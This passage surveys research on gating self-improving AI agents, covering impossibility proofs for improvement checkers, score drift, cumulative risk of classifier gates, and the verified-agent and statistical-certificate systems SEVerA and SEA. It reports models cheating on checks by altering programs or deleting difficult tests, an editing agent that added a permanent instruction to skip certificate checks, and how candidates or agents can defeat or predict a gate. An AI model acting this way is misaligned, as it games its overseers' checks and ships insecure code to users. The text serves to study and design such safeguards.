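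Agent A could reason in a stronger system that proves T sound, but its successor B would then have a weaker system than A, and B's successor would need an even weaker one. The Future of Life Institute mentions several partial solutions, which at the time existed only as proofs on paper. The grant was for a toy model of agents that use them.

The obstacle is less serious if the owner keeps the proof checker outside the agent. A and B then don't have to vouch for each other, because the same checker examines every proof from either of them. The owner still has to assume that T is sound, as mathematicians do with the systems they use, but only once rather than for each new version.

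### A candidate that defeats every perfect gate

Moser and colleagues prove that an outside gate also has a limit, using a deliberately simple score. They treat agents as programs and give a program *p* the score *J(p)* = 1 if it halts and outputs 1 on input 0, and *J(p)* = 0 otherwise. A new version *q* improves on *p* if *J(q)* > *J(p)*. The gate *V(p, q)* must always halt and either accept or reject. It is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement.

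No gate can be both. The proof goes as follows:

1. Assume that *V* is sound and complete.
2. Let the current agent *p* be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0.
3. Write a candidate *q* that runs the gate on itself, by computing *V(p, q)*. If the gate accepts *q*, then *q* outputs 0. If the gate rejects *q*, then *q* outputs 1.
4. If the gate accepts *q*, the score of *q* is 0. The gate has accepted something that is not an improvement, so it is not sound.
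5. If the gate rejects *q*, the score of *q* is 1. The gate has rejected an improvement, so it is not complete.

The gate must do one or the other, so the assumption in step 1 is false. Kleene's recursion theorem, which Zhang and colleagues also used, guarantees that a program like *q* exists.

The same proof works for any score that depends only on what a program does, not on how it is written, as long as some programs score differently from others. For example, the score could be 1 for programs that never reveal a password and 0 for those that do. The candidate would then reveal the password if accepted and keep it secret if rejected.

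For a gate that judges single candidates, this result is close to Rice's theorem from 1953, which says that no program can decide a non-trivial question about the behaviour of all programs. Moser and colleagues acknowledge this and claim credit mainly for applying the idea to self-improvement. They also show that no gate can do the seemingly easier task of picking one improvement from a list of proposals whenever the list contains one, even if the gate can read the code that generates the list. A generator can defeat the gate by offering one candidate like *q* and otherwise only copies of the current agent.

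Making the gate random doesn't help. If a gate that flips coins gave the right answer at least two thirds of the time for every candidate, an ordinary program could work through all the possible flips and always give the right answer, which the theorem rules out. Keeping the gate's code secret stops an attacker from writing *q* directly, but *q* still exists, and an agent that receives the gate's verdicts can gradually learn to predict them. The theorem does not apply to a gate that consults a person, though this doesn't mean a person would judge better.

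The theorem rules out only a gate that is both sound and complete. A gate that rejects every change is sound, and so is the more useful gate that accepts a change only with a valid proof. The second gate will miss infinitely many real improvements. A program could list every change that has a proof by trying all possible proofs, but no program can list all the real improvements under this score. If the gate missed only finitely many, a program could list every real improvement by adding the missed ones to the provable ones, which is impossible.

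The theorem means that an owner who demands proof will sometimes turn down good changes. This is tolerable for safety, because an agent that misses an improvement stays as good as it was, while a single harmful change can do lasting damage. The theorem is therefore no reason to reject proof as a safeguard.

### Time limits and drift

A gate can be both sound and complete if the owner accepts a limited version of the true score. Suppose the gate counts only what a program does within *T* steps, checks a fixed number of proposals, and limits the time for generating each one. It can then run everything and compare the results. The candidate *q* no longer works, because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself. That takes more than *T* steps, so *q* runs out of time and scores 0.

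The guarantee then covers only the score within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which this score rises every time while the true score falls. With ten tasks, it looks like this:

| Version | Solved within the limit (test score) | Solved after the limit | Not solved | Solved in total (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
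| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Each update makes the agent faster at one task and unable to solve another. The gate correctly finds a higher test score five times, but the agent ends up solving half as many tasks as it did at the start. This happens without any attempt to deceive the gate. The paper recommends an occasional test with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

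The method is also harder to apply to an agent that acts in the world. To calculate such an agent's expected score exactly, the gate needs a limited set of actions and observations, a cap on computing time per step, and known probabilities for how the environment will respond. For example, a coding agent's owner does not know the probability of each request a colleague might make next.

The table describes an artificial case, but scores and real quality also diverge in practice. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey, cites a study in which the score used to decide whether to accept updates rose while correctness by an outside measure fell. It also describes an experiment with Hyperagents, a system in which one agent edits both a second agent and its own editing method. Researchers planted tasks that used self-signed certificates,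 which a program should normally reject because no independent authority has confirmed them. The editing agent added a permanent instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean set of tasks. A rule against code that skips the check might have prevented this harm, but someone would have had to think of it beforehand.

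### How small risks add up

A gate that relies on a classifier or a sample of tests will sometimes accept an unsafe change. Suppose it accepts 1 percent of unsafe proposals. If its mistakes are independent, the probability that at least one of 100 unsafe proposals gets through is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

An agent that keeps proposing changes will eventually get an unsafe one accepted if the gate never gets stricter. The owner can make this unlikely by tightening the gate over time, for example by limiting the risk of accepting an unsafe change to 0.01/*n*² for the *n*th proposal. The expected number of unsafe changes accepted then stays below 0.017, however long the agent runs. But a stricter gate also rejects more good changes.

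Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate can limit the total risk and still accept good changes without end. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the *n*th proposal if it is unsafe, and TPRₙ (the true positive rate) the probability that it accepts the proposal if it is safe. The gate must satisfy two conditions:

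Σ δₙ < ∞ and Σ TPRₙ = ∞

According to the paper, a gate that classifies proposals by some measured features can't satisfy both if the risk shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*ᵖ, with *p* greater than 1. The proof relies on a known inequality:

TPRₙ ≤ *C* · δₙ^β, with β between 0 and 1

*C* and β depend on how much safe and unsafe proposals overlap in the measured features. As the permitted risk approaches zero, so does the gate's ability to accept anything good. In the simplest model, the gate measures one number, and its values for safe and unsafe proposals form two bell curves one standard deviation apart. With the schedule above, the best possible gate does this:

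| Proposal | Chance of acceptance if unsafe | Chance of acceptance if safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1% | 9.2% |
| 10th | 0.01% | 0.33% |
| 100th | 0.0001% | 0.009% |

Even if every proposal were good, this gate would accept fewer than one of them on average, however many the agent made.

A sound verifier avoids the problem because its risk is zero at every step, so the total risk stays zero however many steps there are. Scrivens's example starts from model weights already verified as safe with a margin *m*. If a change of size 1 in the weights can alter the relevant behaviour by at most *L*, then all weights within a distance of *m/L* from the verified ones are also safe, and the gate only has to measure that distance.

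In a test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the changes affected 147,456 added weights. All 50 sampled changes within the distance were safe, as were 92 of 100 beyond it. This was not a proof, because the value of *L* was an estimate. "Safe" meant only that the model had not become much worse at predicting text, which has little to do with harm. The paper claims an unconditional guarantee only for systems with up to 17,408 weights.

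The gate in this example also keeps the weights within *m/L* of the original, however many changes it accepts, so those changes may not add up to much improvement. To move the weights further, someone has to verify a new starting point.

The paper also overstates the difference between classifiers and verifiers. "Accept if the distance is less than *m/L*" is itself a yes-or-no rule about a measured number. It avoids the inequality's limit because no unsafe version lies that close, so safe and unsafe proposals don't overlap completely in this feature. A classifier that measured the same distance would avoid the limit too. Either kind of gate needs to measure something that reliably identifies a safe region, and a proof is one way to establish that it does.

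Scrivens is the only author of this preprint. The results cover continuous changes to model weights, so they don't directly apply to notes, scripts or harness code, which change in discrete steps. The theorem also excludes some schedules in which the risk shrinks very slowly. The simpler calculation that gave 63 percent applies to any kind of change, provided the gate's mistakes are independent.

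### SEVerA

It is very hard to prove anything about an arbitrary new version of an agent that contains a language model. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by restricting the form a new version can take. A language model called the planner writes the agent as a program in a simplified form of Dafny, the verification language that Moon and Varshney used for PocketFlow. The program can call other models, and training can later change those models' weights. The owner's specification is a contract that the program must satisfy for every valid input.

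Nobody can prove in advance what a language model will write, so SEVerA wraps each model call in ordinary code:

1. The planner gives the call its own contract, made up of checks that a program can run on a finished output.
2. The wrapper asks the model for an output and runs the checks.
3. If the output fails, the wrapper tells the model which checks failed and asks again, up to a total of five attempts. This is a form of rejection sampling.
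4. If all five outputs fail, a function that uses no model produces the output instead. Dafny must already have proved that this fallback always satisfies the contract.

Every output that leaves the wrapper has either passed the checks or come from the fallback, so it satisfies the contract whatever the model's weights are. Dafny can then treat the call as a function with a known contract and prove that the whole program meets the owner's specification. Training can change how well the model performs its task without invalidating the proof.

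In one kind of task, the agent adds annotations to a program so that Dafny can prove the program correct. Models sometimes cheat by altering the program itself, for example by changing a variable's starting value. The contract therefore requires the output to be a readable program that differs from the original only in its annotations. The fallback returns the original program unchanged.

The coding agent could use the same method to stop itself from deleting difficult tests. Its contract would require a proposed edit to leave all test files unchanged, and the fallback would be to make no edit. This would also prevent it from removing a test that the user calls obsolete. The method suits prohibitions because doing nothing usually complies with them. It doesn't suit a requirement such as "the bug is fixed", because a simple fallback that could always fix the bug would make the model unnecessary.

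SEVerA's planner proposes wrapped calls, then writes a program that uses them. Dafny either proves the program correct or returns errors for the planner to fix. Training then adjusts the models whose weights are accessible, rewarding them for solving the task and for satisfying the contracts without the fallback. SEVerA also shows the planner where a verified program did badly, so that it can write a better one. After ten rounds, SEVerA returns the verified program with the highest score.

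Banerjee and colleagues tested SEVerA on four kinds of tasks. The table covers three of them and compares SEVerA with a leading earlier system for each.

| Tasks | What the specification requires | Success, earlier system | Violations, earlier system | Success, SEVerA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotating programs (HumanEvalDafny) | Only annotations change | 86.9% | 4.0% | 97.0% |
| Annotating programs (DafnyBench) | Only annotations change | 81.6% | 8.2% | 89.1% |
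| Customer service, shop | Agent-C's checker permits every tool call | 42.2% | 0% | 53.6% |
| Customer service, airline | Agent-C's checker permits every tool call | 39.4% | 0% | 52.6% |
| Writing formulas for maths problems (GSM-Symbolic) | The formula is well formed | 44.7% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The fourth kind of task was to find a formula that fits noisy measurements and stays within known bounds. SEVerA found a formula it could prove correct in 33 of 35 cases. On new data, PySR broke the bounds in about 63 percent of cases and LLM-SR in 31 to 34 percent. The two cases that SEVerA didn't solve illustrate a drawback of a sound gate, which has to reject whatever it can't prove.

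SEVerA had no violations in any of the tests but, as with Agent-C, this mainly confirms that the software works. The success rates are more informative. When the researchers ran the same search without the specification, the agent succeeded less often, in 49.4 percent of the shop tasks and 44.7 percent of the airline tasks, and violated the rules in 10.3 and 25.5 percent respectively. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that a specification pushes the planner towards better programs by blocking shortcuts.

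These gains were measured on only 38 airline tasks and 47 maths problems, which remained after the researchers set aside others for training and examples. SEVerA led Agent-C by five airline tasks. Training raised its success on the maths problems from 53.2 to 66.0 percent, or by six problems, and this was the only experiment in which the researchers trained a language model. They couldn't train Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that annotated programs, because its weights aren't public, and training on the long customer service conversations would have cost too much.

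The fallback produced the final output for 2.1 percent of the maths problems but for 21.6 percent of the airline tasks. By itself, it solved only 5.4 percent of the airline tasks.

The proof also rests on several things that SEVerA doesn't check. The functions that test the outputs must do what their contracts state, always finish, and have no side effects. The axioms about them must be true, and Dafny's translation into Python must preserve the program's meaning. Even a simple check can be wrong. Earlier checkers that compared programs as text missed some of the altered programs, and with one of those checkers SEVerA would have "proved" a cheating agent correct. In the customer service tasks, any mistake in Agent-C's version of the company's rules becomes a mistake in the proof.

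SEVerA keeps a specification in force when the agent's program and weights change. The planner, the verifier and the checking functions stay fixed, and the search ends before the agent starts its tasks. Any script the agent later saved for itself would also have to be verified.

### SEA's statistical certificates

SEVerA uses proof only for the firm requirements and picks the best verified program by its score. Many changes affect only performance, which nobody can prove in advance. For example, only trials can show whether a new instruction makes the coding agent better at finding bugs. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) presents SEA, an architecture that judges such changes statistically. The base model stays fixed, and the agent can modify only its harness and a small component that chooses between short strategy instructions. For each decision, the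 software records a certificate with the verdict and how much of an overall error budget the decision used.

Ordinary statistical tests assume that the number of trials is fixed in advance. If a gate checks the results after every trial and stops as soon as the new version is ahead, it will often accept a worthless change by chance. An anytime-valid test avoids this, and can be pictured as a series of bets. The gate starts with a stake of 1, bets on each trial that the new version is better, and can accept the change once the stake reaches 100. If the new version is in fact no better, the bets are at best fair, so the probability that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1 percent, however often the gate checks.

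To limit the total risk, the gate divides its error budget among the changes. With a total budget of 5 percent, it could allow 2.5 percent for the first change, 1.25 percent for the second, and so on. The stake would then have to reach 40 for the first change and 80 for the second. SEA takes this approach from the earlier Statistical Gödel Machine, which accepts evidence of this kind in place of a proof.

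Such a gate can also do better than Scrivens's inequality suggests, because the inequality assumes that the gate has no more information about later proposals than about earlier ones. Scrivens calculates that, with the two bell curves and an expected total of one unsafe acceptance, the best classifier would accept only about 87 of a million good proposals. If the gate could take 23 independent measurements of each proposal instead of one, it could accept about half of the good proposals at the same risk. But more trials don't help with a danger that none of them can reveal, such as a harmful response to a request that the test tasks never include.

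SEA's budget also counts an "error" only when the gate accepts a change that is not an improvement by the gate's own measure, so an unsafe change can go uncounted. A new version could receive its certificate for fixing more bugs and still break a rule that no test covers.

The certificates also have a theoretical gap, because most of the theorems behind them assume that the tasks and the method of evaluation don't depend on the agent. A self-modifying agent influences both, for example when it writes the tests for its own work. Sengupta points out that a theorem's conclusion may still be true when its assumptions fail, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. The paper proves no new guarantees for this situation and leaves open whether the old ones hold.

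In tests on 52 programming tasks, SEA raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with the model GLM 5.2 and from 29 to 34 with a GPT model. Each setup ran only once, so chance could explain gains of this size. Sengupta left the gate for harness changes out of these runs because it took too long, so the results don't show whether statistical certificates can control an agent that edits its own harness.
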